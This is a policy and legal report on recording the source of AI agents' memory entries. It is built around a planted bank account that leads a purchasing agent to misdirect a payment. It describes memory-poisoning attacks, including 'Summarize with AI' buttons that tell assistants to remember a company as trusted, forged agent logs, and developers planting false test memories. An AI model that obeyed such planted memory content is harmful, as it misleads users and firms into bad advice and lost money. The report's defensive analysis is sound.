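A business that plants an entry knows who it is and what it wants the assistant to remember. It profits from the entry, while the user bears the risk of bad advice. It could easily disclose the attempt, for instance by relabelling its button "Summarize and save us as a trusted source". On this view, whoever gains from an entry should have to name themselves as its source.

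The argument fits the buttons well. Microsoft found that every case involved a real company, not hackers or scammers, so there is a company to hold to the rule. The makers of the ready-made tools, who promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory", also benefit. A recipe site that installs such a plugin may never have read the prompt the plugin sends. Changing the plugin's default label would be easier than pursuing every site that uses it.

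A company that shows the prompt when visitors hover over the button has a weak claim to have disclosed it if the label mentions only a summary. Visitors on a phone usually can't hover.

In the case of account 4471, the duty would not stop the thief, who already ignores the law against fraud. But the real supplier also gains when customers pay the right account, so it has a reason to sign its bank details or send them through a channel that customers can verify. If enough suppliers did this, an unsigned account number on a website would look suspicious. The firm's software would still need to record that the number was unsigned.

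### The party that relies on the entry

A false note about a supplier's bank account causes no loss until someone pays into that account. The firm using the agent decides what it may pay for, knows how much is at stake and can call the supplier on a number it already had. The firm is therefore the last party able to prevent the loss, which is a reason to make it establish the note's source before paying. Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, told Help Net Security that organisations should govern AI memory as strictly as secrets and identities. This would include monitoring where memories come from, giving them expiry dates and requiring explicit authorisation.

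However, a deployer can check only what it receives. If the memory store has no source field, the firm can refuse to pay on the basis of memory, but it can't find out where the number came from. A large customer could make a source field a condition of purchase, but a small firm usually has to accept the product as sold. Placing the whole duty on deployers would also give providers less reason to add the field.

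In a consumer product, the user is the one who relies on the entry. Microsoft advises users to hover over links before clicking, look through their stored memories, delete any they don't remember creating and clear the memory periodically. Microsoft acknowledges in the same report that users who suspected manipulation wouldn't know how to check for it or fix it. It also gives security teams sample searches for suspicious links in email, Teams messages and recorded clicks, but these cover only up to 30 days of raw data, and a memory can easily last longer.

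Dividing the duty avoids most of these objections. The agent framework would record the channel, address and time, and save the page. The firm would make the phone call and decide what a note from a web page may justify. OWASP's *Input threats* similarly allows that monitoring may be better left to the deployer or the platform in some deployments.

The firm needs both the record and the rule. The record alone doesn't stop any payments, and without it the rule also holds up payments to accounts that came from signed contracts.

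### Anonymous and confidential sources

Naming a source can also do harm. Suppose an employee tells the firm's shared assistant, in confidence, that a supplier is padding its invoices. If the memory entry includes the employee's name, anyone with access to that memory can see it, but if the entry gives no source, nobody can tell the tip from text copied from a web page.

If only auditors can see the full record, as Lin and colleagues suggest, the shared entry might read "from an employee, identity held by the audit team". In a team of four, the time and channel may still be enough to identify the employee.

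When a source is anonymous, the software has no identity to withhold, but it can still record the channel and that the author is unknown. The firewall that Xu and colleagues designed gives unknown sources the lowest authority. Under that rule, an anonymous tip could prompt the firm to look at the invoices, but it couldn't authorise cancelling the contract.

Treating unknown sources as weak risks excluding legitimate evidence. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Karunanidhi (2026) in which stronger penalties for untrusted sources could have this effect, although they could also restore an agent's accuracy under attack. A reasonable duty would be to record whatever information the software has about the source, and to note when the author is unknown, without requiring anyone to identify a person.

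### The burden on small providers

Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, shows what one developer can manage. Biotrackr, a side project with a single user, analyses personal health data and saves its conversations. It records each message's time, role (user or assistant) and the names of any tools used. It doesn't scan messages before saving them, raise alerts about unusual activity or delete old conversations automatically. Velida sees little need for automatic deletion at the current level of use, which seems fair for a private project.

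Biotrackr saves the assistant's answers but not the raw results from its tools. This keeps text planted in a tool result from going straight into storage, though the assistant could still repeat it in an answer. It also discards evidence of what the assistant read. If the purchasing agent had worked this way, the record would show that it wrote about account 4471 after using the browser, but not which page it had read.

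Free software can make better source tracking less expensive. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes one such tool, which tracks the class of source behind an entry and can restore earlier snapshots. But a class such as "tool output" wouldn't lead an investigator to the supplier's website.

Even a one-person provider could reasonably be expected to record the channel, the time and the page address or file name. Signed logs and full lineage take more work, but it makes sense to require them when an agent can move money or disclose private data. The provider's size is a poor guide to what to require, because one developer could run an agent that pays invoices for a hundred firms.

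### What the standards bodies recommend

Published guidance generally supports recording the source but is less clear about who should do it. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (OWASP, December 2025), a list of security risks drawn up with more than 100 experts, includes an entry on memory and context poisoning. According to Velida, the entry's nine guidelines include requiring source attribution, scanning every new memory and allowing only authenticated, curated sources.

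Another guideline is to prevent an agent's own output from automatically re-entering trusted memory. This would have kept the supplier note out, because the agent wrote it. A strict reading would also exclude almost every derived memory, including harmless summaries. A more workable reading is that the agent may save such entries but shouldn't treat them as trusted just because it wrote them.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) gives more detailed advice, recommending that teams track where knowledge originates and how it changes, keep versions, and seek outside validation before a change persists across sessions. In one scenario, close to the supplier's case, an attacker gets a business assistant to replace a vendor's bank details, and the user, trusting the assistant, sends the money. The guide addresses developers, architects, platform engineers and security staff together. It says to "require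 source attribution for memory updates" but doesn't say which of them should supply it.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is more specific about where builders should check content. It warns against validating only what arrives through the public interface and ignoring tool results, messages from other agents and the consolidation of existing memories. The supplier note came in through one of these other routes.

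The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported in February that the programme would address agents' identity, security and ability to work together. The same month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. On its page for that work, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST still describes a potential project and asks whether a demonstration would be useful. NIST is also adapting its security controls for AI, with proposed use cases for single agents and groups of agents.

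Better agent identity would help establish which agent wrote the supplier note. Finding the web page would also require a record of what the agent had read. The guidance could matter even if it stays voluntary, since the law firm Pillsbury expects it may influence procurement requirements and companies' checks on their vendors.

The most exact requirements come from Lin and colleagues, who set out five:

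- **Write authorization.** Every entry has an authenticated source and passes a check before the system saves it.
- **Provenance visibility.** An auditor can trace every entry through any summaries and merges to the original write.
- **Principal-scoped retrieval.** A search returns only entries that the person or agent asking may see.
- **Rollbackability.** The system can restore an earlier state without undoing later deletions or access changes.
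- **Verified forgetting.** After a deletion, the chance of recovering the content stays below a limit fixed in advance, for stated tests and routes of access.

The first of these is, in symbols,

∀m ∈ Mₜ: src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1

Every entry in the memory must have a source, and a check must have approved that source for that entry when the entry was written. An approval flag that the source sets for itself doesn't count.

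The supplier note could meet both conditions of this test if the system lists the purchasing agent as the source and the firm's policy lets the agent write notes. Provenance visibility would reveal the problem, because the record would have to lead back to the web page. Lin and colleagues point out that the write check is only as good as the policy it applies, and that using a stored value in an action requires separate checks on its factual basis and on permission to act.

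A store that saved nothing could satisfy several of these requirements. Lin and colleagues therefore also require the agent to reach a minimum score on legitimate tasks, set higher than it could reach with its memory turned off. They let the evaluator define the system's boundary, so a memory provider could include only its own database and leave out the browser where the note originated.

### Memories made up by the developer

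A developer that tests an agent often writes the agent's memories. It might load the memory "User approved automatic renewal on 3 March" to see whether the agent charges the customer, or train a false fact into a model to study what the model does with it. The developer doesn't have to investigate where this content came from, because the developer made it up.

At a minimum, the developer can label the entry "synthetic" in the software's own records, where auditors can see the label but the model can't, so the test isn't affected. The label also protects customers if someone later copies the test store into a live service, because an action gate could refuse to treat the invented approval as real.

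Whether to tell the model is a harder question. Finnveden (2025), in *Being honest with AIs*, argues that developers will sometimes need a model to believe them, for example when they offer a possibly misaligned model something in return for cooperation. A model that has seen many invented scenarios has good reason to think the offer is invented too. Finnveden proposes reserving a recognisable form of message in which the developer never lies, while still allowing fiction everywhere else.

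The obvious objection is that tests would stop working, because a model could treat every unmarked message as a possible test and behave well just in case. How serious this is depends on how often the developer uses the mark. Let *t* be the share of conversations that are tests and *m* the share of real conversations that carry the mark. The probability that an unmarked conversation is a test is then

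P(test | unmarked) = t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − m))

Suppose 2% of conversations are tests. If the developer marks one real conversation in a thousand, an unmarked conversation still has about a 2% chance of being a test. If the developer marks 90% of real conversations, that chance rises to about 17%. Rare marks therefore do little to reveal which conversations are tests, but they can't help an agent decide whether an ordinary memory, such as an approval from last March, is genuine.

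Attackers could also copy the mark. A model can't verify a digital signature just by reading it, so the surrounding software would have to check the developer's signature, add the mark itself and remove any imitation from web pages, files and users' messages. The same rule stops a web page from choosing its own source label. These checks wouldn't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model also controls the surrounding software.

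Another difficulty is that the model has to learn what the mark means, probably through training, which developers can also use to implant false beliefs. The promise would be more credible if it were public and outsiders could audit how the developer used the mark.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic says it cares about being honest with Claude, but weighs this against the need to test Claude in artificial scenarios. It also hopes to find ways for Claude to trust Anthropic "when it counts". These statements of intent don't commit the company to labelling test material or to keeping one channel free of falsehoods.

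For an agent with lasting memory, the developer can also delete the invented approval after the test, or mark it as part of a test. This doesn't affect the test's result, but later models may learn to recognise similar tests if they train on the corrected records.

A fact trained into the weights is harder to take back because there is no entry to correct. The developer can keep the training documents and a list of the affected model versions, and tell anyone who receives one of those models. Results from Mayne and colleagues suggest that, to remove a model's belief that cakes bake at 450°F, the developer should teach the correct temperature as well as calling the old one false, and then test whether the belief has gone.

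## What existing law requires to be disclosed or logged

The main EU and US laws that can apply to an AI system's memory would probably not have required anyone to record that account 4471 came from a web page. They protect personal data, regulate certain high-risk uses of AI and restrict advertising to consumers, but the supplier note contains a company's bank details. If the note had been about a job applicant or had promoted a product, some demanding duties would have applied.

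### Logs for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on logging. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text as amended in July 2026. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. A public authority can demand a provider's logs, but these articles do not give that right to the person an entry describes.

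None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates don't depend on technical standards being ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore go years without recording the sources of its notes.

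Paying suppliers is not on the high-risk list, so the purchasing agent would stay outside these rules even after 2027. Screening job applicants is on the list, and if the firm used a general-purpose assistant for that, the firm could become the provider in law by changing the system's intended purpose.

Suppose that assistant reads a stranger's forum post and saves the note "Applicant left her last job after a dispute". Article 12 calls for logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. Saving a note that affects a hiring decision is arguably such an event, but the article doesn't require the log to identify the forum post. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input that produced a match and identify the people who checked it. Janssen likewise reads Article 12 as not requiring links between logged events. ISO/IEC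 24970, a technical standard on AI logging, may add detail. It entered its final draft ballot in August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*.

Under Article 10 of the Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage their training data with attention to how they collected it and where it originated. That would cover synthetic documents used to train a false fact into a model's weights, but not the forum note, which leaves the weights unchanged. The note fits the Act's definition of "input data", the material on which a system bases an output. A deployer that controls input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative, but this duty doesn't require the deployer to record the data's source.

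Article 25 may be more useful in practice. A provider of a high-risk system and the companies supplying its tools or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use that agreement to get page addresses from a browser tool, or a source field from a memory service. The July changes allow fines for breaching this duty. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from it.

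The Act also excludes testing before a product reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. A developer that loads an invented approval into a test agent in the laboratory has no duty under the Act to label it.

### Resistance to planted content

Article 15, which applies from the same postponed dates, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. This wording is broad enough to cover an injected memory. The article's list of specific attacks includes poisoned training data and poisoned model components but not poisoned memory. It also includes inputs designed to make a model err, and a web page written to plant a false note in memory fits that description.

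A provider that ignored memory attacks would therefore have a weak defence. But a provider could try to comply by filtering suspicious text, without recording where any entry came from.

Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. An agent that rereads its own notes has this kind of feedback loop, though a provider could argue that a model with fixed weights isn't learning.

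### Marking text written by AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*.

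The duty probably does not cover the purchasing agent's note, even though AI wrote it, if only the agent ever reads it. Such a note would likely fall under one of the exclusions in the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). These exclude intermediate steps such as a model's reasoning, output that passes only between machines, and very short output such as single words and captions.

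A long profile that the user can open and read is more likely to be covered. Even then, the voluntary code of practice for providers requires a watermark only for free-form text of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), according to the law firm Freshfields. The code makes internal logging optional.

A mark on the supplier note would have shown only that an AI system wrote it, which the firm already knew. The European Commission also states that Article 50 does not require providers to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed.

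### Telling people where data about them came from

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring that the source of a memory be named. It has applied since 2018 and covers information about an identifiable living person, whether or not the AI system is high-risk. "Alice was promoted to admin" is clearly personal data. The supplier note is not covered if the supplier is a company, but may be if the supplier is a self-employed plumber.

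The duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Two provisions deal with sources:

- **Article 14(2)(f).** A controller that got data about Alice from someone else must tell her the source without being asked, normally within a month.
- **Article 15(1)(g).** If Alice asks for her data, the controller must give her "any available information" about the source of whatever it didn't collect from her.

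The word "available" could allow a controller whose memory program discards sources to reply that it has nothing to disclose. The controller probably should have kept the source, because Article 14 has no such qualifier and the controller must be able to show that it complied. But Article 14 excuses a controller from giving notice when that would take disproportionate effort, and the GDPR's preamble accepts general information when the data came from various sources that the controller can't separate. The description "from colleagues and public websites" might then be enough, but it wouldn't help Alice find the person who made the claim.

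A controller doesn't have to name a source for information that the user supplied. A provider could therefore tell a user, in good faith, that a preference planted by a "Summarize with AI" button came from them.

The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activities, so someone who tells their own assistant about a friend's illness has no duty to notify the friend. The exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for such activities, so the assistant's provider may still have duties. The EU's Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the public street. An assistant that uses private notes in dealings with strangers could also fall outside the exemption. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, excludes domestic use from its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence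 from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), but notes that legal duties may still arise from such use.

### Accuracy, correction and erasure

Controllers must also keep personal data accurate. People can have errors corrected and, in many cases, have their data erased. The UK has kept a version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, discusses agents' memory in *Data protection and privacy risks*. UK law treats data as inaccurate if it is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". An invented preference meets that definition, so a user who finds one can demand its correction without proving who planted it.

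People the ICO consulted warned that one false entry in an agent's memory is likely to affect many decisions. The remedy could be as simple as resetting a preference or as difficult as changing the model. The ICO holds that organisations stay responsible for the data their agents process, even if they blame the agent.

To correct or erase an entry properly, the controller has to find everything derived from it. According to APD's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output*, the Spanish authority considers traceability necessary for answering people's requests, including those about prompts and other intermediate material that contains personal data. It also recommends separating users' memories from the organisation's and setting strict retention periods, as Osborne Clarke explains. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*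 points out that logs can themselves hold too much data or become intrusive monitoring, so keeping more of them is not always better.

The GDPR allows a controller to refuse erasure when it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. This would support moving the saved web page into an evidence store once the supplier reports the missing €18,400, but not keeping every page the agent has ever read in case a dispute arises.

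Controllers must also take appropriate security measures. The ICO and the AEPD both list false information planted in an agent's memory (memory poisoning) among the risks, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* and Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*. An organisation whose agent remembers personal data therefore already has to consider memory poisoning. The AI Act's rule on such attacks won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

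### The credit-reporting model

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to delete a disputed entry that nobody can verify. Lenders and other "furnishers" send the bureaus information about consumers, and the bureaus sell reports to companies deciding on loans, jobs or tenancies. A company that refuses someone because of a report must tell them which bureau supplied it. The consumer can then see the file and, in most cases, the sources of the information in it.

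A dispute proceeds in steps:

1. The consumer tells the bureau that an item is wrong.
2. The bureau notifies the furnisher within five business days and investigates free of charge, normally within 30 days.
3. It corrects or deletes anything that is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify.
4. It can restore a deleted item only if the furnisher certifies that the item is complete and accurate, and it must then tell the consumer.

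US credit reporting law requires a bureau to delete a disputed item it can't verify, which gives the bureau a reason to keep good records. This is the most valuable part of the law for AI memory. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a controller with no record of the source may have little to disclose.

The Act itself would rarely cover an assistant. It applies to businesses that regularly gather information on consumers to supply reports that others use in decisions about credit, insurance, employment and similar matters. A shop's notes on its own dealings with a customer are not such a report, but a service that pooled assistants' notes on tenants and sold them to landlords would probably be covered.

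Lawmakers could copy the procedure for AI memory, but it would only partly fit, because furnishers are known businesses with legal duties of their own, while the source of a memory may be a stranger, like the one who posted account 4471. If the firm asked the website to confirm the account number, it would get the same number back. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), which involved a similar problem, a US appeals court held that a bureau may have to look beyond the original source when it has reason to doubt that source, depending on the cost of checking and the harm an error could do. For the supplier note, that would mean calling the phone number in the old contract.

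The general right to see a credit file excludes risk scores, which have separate rules. Many derived memories resemble a score more than a lender's report, because the system inferred them. A similar right for AI memory would need to cover these inferences, or an assistant could disclose a user's messages while withholding its conclusions about the user. The thirty days allowed for investigating a dispute would also be far too long when an agent is about to send a payment. Rules like these suit lasting profiles that affect what people are offered, and they would work best alongside an action gate.

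### When an electronic record counts as a person's act

Under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure reliably identifies the person. The legal effect of the record depends on its context and on any agreement between the parties.

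A company that wanted to charge a customer based on the memory entry "User approved automatic renewal on 3 March" would have to show that the customer gave that approval. A valid signature from the company's own software wouldn't prove it. If a developer invented the entry for a test, there was no approval to attribute to the customer.

A court could treat sending the message through a "Summarize with AI" button as the user's act and still find that it had little effect, since the label offered only a summary. The section also covers only business, commercial or governmental dealings between people who have agreed to deal electronically, so it does not cover a stored preference for a recipe site until someone relies on that preference in such a dealing.

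Under the official comment on section 9, the acts of a person's software agent count as that person's own. If the purchasing agent orders goods because of a planted memory, the firm would find it hard to disown the order merely because a machine placed it. ComplexDiscovery cites a similar Canadian decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal refused to treat an airline's chatbot as a separate legal entity. Different rules would apply to the €18,400 itself, even in the United States, because the Act excludes most bank payment orders.

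Section 9 doesn't require anyone to record the source of an entry, but a party that did will find it easier to prove whose act the entry reflects.

### Undisclosed advertising

The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons face more direct rules. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Offering a summary button that also instructs the assistant to trust the company seems to qualify. The FTC wouldn't have to count the memories the buttons created, because the test is whether the practice is likely to mislead.

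The FTC's endorsement guides define an endorsement as advertising that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. An assistant that later recommends the company as a trusted source gives that impression. Under the guides, disclosures should be difficult to miss, and text that appears only when a visitor hovers over a button does not meet that standard. In 2016 the FTC settled with the retailer Lord & Taylor over a paid magazine article and influencers' posts that appeared independent. Unlike those messages, the buttons' prompts go to an assistant before they affect people, so a company could argue that the later recommendation is the assistant's own, but that argument is weak if the company wrote the instruction to recommend it.

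In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from hiding the commercial purpose of a practice when this is likely to affect a consumer's decision. The E-Commerce Directive comes closer to requiring that the source be named, because online advertising must be identifiable as advertising and show on whose behalf it appears. A prompt written to promote a company would probably count as advertising even though software reads it first. The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, in force since February 2025, is less likely to apply because it covers only techniques that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

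All these duties fall on the advertiser and don't require the assistant's provider to record that a message came from a link. Private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, while EU consumers harmed by an unfair practice are entitled to remedies. The EU's unfair-practices rules protect only consumers, so they wouldn't help a firm whose purchasing agent had learned to favour a particular vendor.

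### The duties compared

| Duty | Who has it | Who benefits | Gap for AI memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: keep event logs (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Authorities, and the companies monitoring the system | No explicit source field, and most assistants are not high-risk |
| AI Act: resist manipulation (same dates) | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers and people affected by the system | A provider can filter content without recording its source |
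| AI Act: mark AI-generated content | Providers of generative AI | People who see the content | Notes that only machines read are probably excluded, and a mark doesn't name the source |
| GDPR: disclose the source of personal data | Controllers | The person the data describes | The source may be unavailable or described only in general terms, and company data is excluded |
| GDPR: accuracy, correction, erasure and security | Controllers (processors share the security duty) | The person the data describes | Derived entries are hard to find without lineage |
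| US credit reporting: disclose sources and investigate disputes | Credit bureaus and furnishers | Consumers | The law rarely covers an assistant's notes |
| US electronic transactions: show whose act a record was | The party relying on the record | Parties to the transaction | No duty to record the source |
| Advertising law: disclose promotion | The advertiser | Mainly consumers | No duty on the assistant's provider to label the entry |

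## Authenticating a document in court and authenticating a memory

Suppose the firm is insured against fraud by outsiders but not mistakes by its staff, and the insurer refuses to cover the €18,400. The firm sues in a US federal court and offers its agent's memory store as an exhibit to show that an outsider's web page led the agent to pay account 4471. The firm must first authenticate the exhibit.

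Such records already appear in lawsuits. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer, hired by the manufacturer 3M as an expert witness, who produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during a deposition. The history included a request to show how 3M was "0% at fault". The firm has more to explain with a memory store, which mostly holds the agent's rewordings, than with a chat history, which preserves what the user typed.

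### A low threshold

The Federal Rules of Evidence require the proponent, the party that offers an item, to authenticate it. Under Rule 901(a), the proponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the proponent claims. A judge who doubts the item may therefore still have to let the jury see it. The jury decides whether it is genuine after hearing the other side.

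For most other preliminary questions, such as whether a witness qualifies as an expert, the proponent must persuade the judge that the fact is more likely true than not, a standard the Supreme Court set in 1987. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, describes the standard for authenticity as low in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) and recommends writing the stricter general standard into the text of Rule 104.

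How much the firm has to prove depends on what it claims. It can easily support the claim that a file came from its memory provider, but that wouldn't help it much against the insurer. It needs more evidence to show that the file is the note its agent read before paying.

The nearest counterpart to Rule 901(a) in a memory system is the write authorization that Lin and colleagues propose, which requires every entry to have an authenticated source and an approval before the system saves it. The agents that Dash and colleagues tested had no such requirement, and their software saved whatever the model selected.

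The agent also never has to state what the entry is. "Supplier is paid at account 4471" could be the supplier's announcement, a stranger's claim or the agent's guess, and a court could not apply Rule 901(a) until someone said which. A source field makes the agent specify this when it writes the entry, which is useful even if nobody checks the answer until later.

### Witnesses, features and processes

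Rule 901(b) lists examples of proof that meets the threshold. The simplest is testimony from a witness who knows what the item is. NC Criminal Law's *Case summaries* (2026) reports the North Carolina case *State v. Leggett*, in which a woman authenticated videos of her husband sexually assaulting her while she was unconscious. She recognised herself and him in the videos, and testified that she had found them in his email account.

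A user who confirms "yes, I asked it to remember that" does the same for a memory entry. A digital signature also ties the entry to someone, but unlike a witness, it can't be questioned about how the key's owner learned the account number. In the supplier's case, no person saw the agent write the note, and the agent would be a poor witness because it usually keeps nothing else from the session.

A proponent can also rely on an item's distinctive features, together with the circumstances. The Iowa Supreme Court applied its state's version of this rule on 9 October 2026 in *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish its digital history (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The woman recognised her bedroom, her clothing,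 her body and a tattoo on the defendant's hand. The court held that this was enough to authenticate the video, without testimony from anyone who had witnessed the abuse or operated the camera.

Those features counted as evidence because she knew them independently of the video. A memory entry seldom has features that can be checked this way. The agent rewrites what it reads, so the supplier note would be in the agent's style no matter who supplied the number. The forged decision logs in FARMA, the attack that plants false records of an agent's past work, also look like real ones. An entry that mentions something only the user could have known would be better evidence, but anyone can read an account number on a public website.

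The third kind of proof, under Rule 901(b)(9), suits memory best. The proponent describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. An engineer could testify that every write passes through one piece of software, which fills in the source and signs the record. The insurer's lawyer should then ask whether the software worked that way. An engineer who hadn't looked closely at SuperLocalMemory's trust-score code, which was ineffective, could have sworn in good faith that it worked.

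"Accurate" also has a narrow meaning for a process like this. Logging software can produce a perfect record of a false web page.

The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for eliminating Rule 901(b)(9), according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, which examines how courts use the rule in federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. Repeal would remove the most natural way to authenticate a memory log, but a judge could still accept the same testimony because the list in Rule 901(b) only gives examples.

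A record of another record raises a further problem. In *State v. Manning*, another Iowa case, the trial court admitted a police body-camera recording of a store's video. An appeals court ordered a new trial because no witness had properly authenticated the body-camera recording, but the state's Supreme Court reinstated the conviction, as the appellate blog On Brief reports. The supplier note is also a record of another record, and an engineer can vouch for the agent's software but knows nothing about the website it read.

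### Certified records and matching copies

Calling an engineer to court is expensive, so since 2017 the federal rules have allowed a written certificate signed by a qualified person instead. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, usually verified by showing that the copy and the original have the same hash. Under both rules, the proponent must notify the other side in advance and make the record and certificate available for inspection.

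The memory provider could certify its version history for the firm under Rule 902(13), and a technician could certify the exported copy under Rule 902(14). The technician's certificate would show only that the copy matches the store as it was when copied. If an employee edited the note on Monday and the technician copied the store on Tuesday, the hashes would still match. To rule out the edit, the firm needs a hash from before Monday.

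The official notes to both rules address the supplier's problem. Under one note, a certificate can establish that a printout shows a web page containing a defamatory statement, but the defendant can still object that somebody else put the statement there. The other note makes the same point about files on a defendant's hard drive. In this report's terms, the certificates establish integrity and part of the lineage, but not the origin.

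They also don't establish reliability. An Arizona appeals court drew that distinction in 2026 in a case where the item's maker was known. Christopher Pelkey's sister had used AI to create a video of him addressing the judge at his killer's sentencing. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that the court threw out the 10-year sentence because the video was unreliable. The video presented what his sister imagined he would say as his own statements. An agent does something similar, with less at stake, when it files its own inference under "the user said".

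### Admission by default

Courts admit most exhibits without dispute. If the opponent doesn't object in time, the judge usually admits the item, and the opponent usually can't challenge that decision on appeal. The important difference between a court and a memory system is that a court gives someone with a reason to object a chance to do so.

| | Exhibit in a federal court | Entry in a typical memory store |
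|---|---|---|
| Who wants it in | A party that must say what it is | An agent that need not explain it |
| Who can object | An opponent who has usually seen it beforehand | Nobody, before the agent saves it |
| Who decides | The judge, then the jury | The model that chose to save it |
| What it can affect | One dispute, sometimes for one stated purpose | Any later request that retrieves it |
| How long it matters | Until the case ends | Until someone deletes it |

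Only the outsider knew the number in the supplier note was false. The supplier and the employee would have objected to the note, but the supplier couldn't see the firm's memory and the employee didn't know the note existed.

The limit to one dispute also protects people. Under Rule 105, if a party asks, a judge who admits an item for one purpose must tell the jury not to use it for another. Memory software can do something similar with labels such as those in SAFE-Mem, which let a note support an answer but not a payment. Without labels, an agent can save a remark while comparing suppliers and use it a month later to decide where to send money.

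Authenticating every entry would be impractical for an agent that saves dozens of notes a day. An action gate works more like a court, requiring proof only when someone wants to rely on a memory for something important. Louck's TMA-NM works roughly this way.

A gate still has no opposing party to challenge the record. It applies its rule to whatever the record contains, and it searches for the old contract with a different account number only if someone has programmed it to.

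### Draft Rule 901(c)

Furman's committee has been studying AI evidence since 2023. One of its concerns is "deepfakes", realistic fabrications made with generative AI. It has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for them, which works in two steps:

1. The party challenging an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part.
2. The proponent must then persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

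The second step is the main change. Today, testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video is usually enough to put it before the jury, even if the other side has credible evidence of fabrication. Under the draft, that testimony would not ordinarily be enough, because someone who knows the people may sincerely mistake a fake for a real recording. The draft also covers items with a certificate under Rule 902, so the firm couldn't avoid the new rule by using a certificate.

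Daniel Capra, the law professor who prepares the committee's drafts, cited two decisions that the rule would change. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a deepfake, and a dissenting judge objected that the majority was in effect making proponents disprove fabrication every time. A federal court in Virginia, by contrast, held that a witness's testimony was enough for authentication despite a credible challenge.

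The Iowa court would probably have decided *Amyda* the same way under the draft. The defendant's lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video. The court held that speculation did not raise a genuine question about the video's authenticity, so it also rejected his objection that the video was only a copy. According to On Brief, Justice Edward Mansfield wrote the unanimous opinion. He also attends the federal committee's meetings as a liaison.

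Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department objected to the draft, asking how an honest challenger could complete the first step if nobody can detect a good fake. Capra answered by pointing to circumstantial evidence of provenance, such as which device an item came from or whether it sits among genuine items. Furman worried about the opposite problem, that a defendant might shift the burden with only a sworn statement that he isn't the man in the video. Capra replied that a judge would still have to find the statement sufficient.

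The draft rule fits memory stores awkwardly because its definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text, and a language model wrote nearly everything in the purchasing agent's store. That alone shouldn't make the notes fabrications. When Shapiro asked about AI-made images in child exploitation cases, Capra explained that the rule would not cover an image the government offers as AI-made, because the government isn't passing it off as something else. By the same reasoning, the supplier note is authentic if the firm offers it as the agent's summary. But a note would be a fabrication if a manager had a chatbot invent it after the loss and the firm offered it as an old one.

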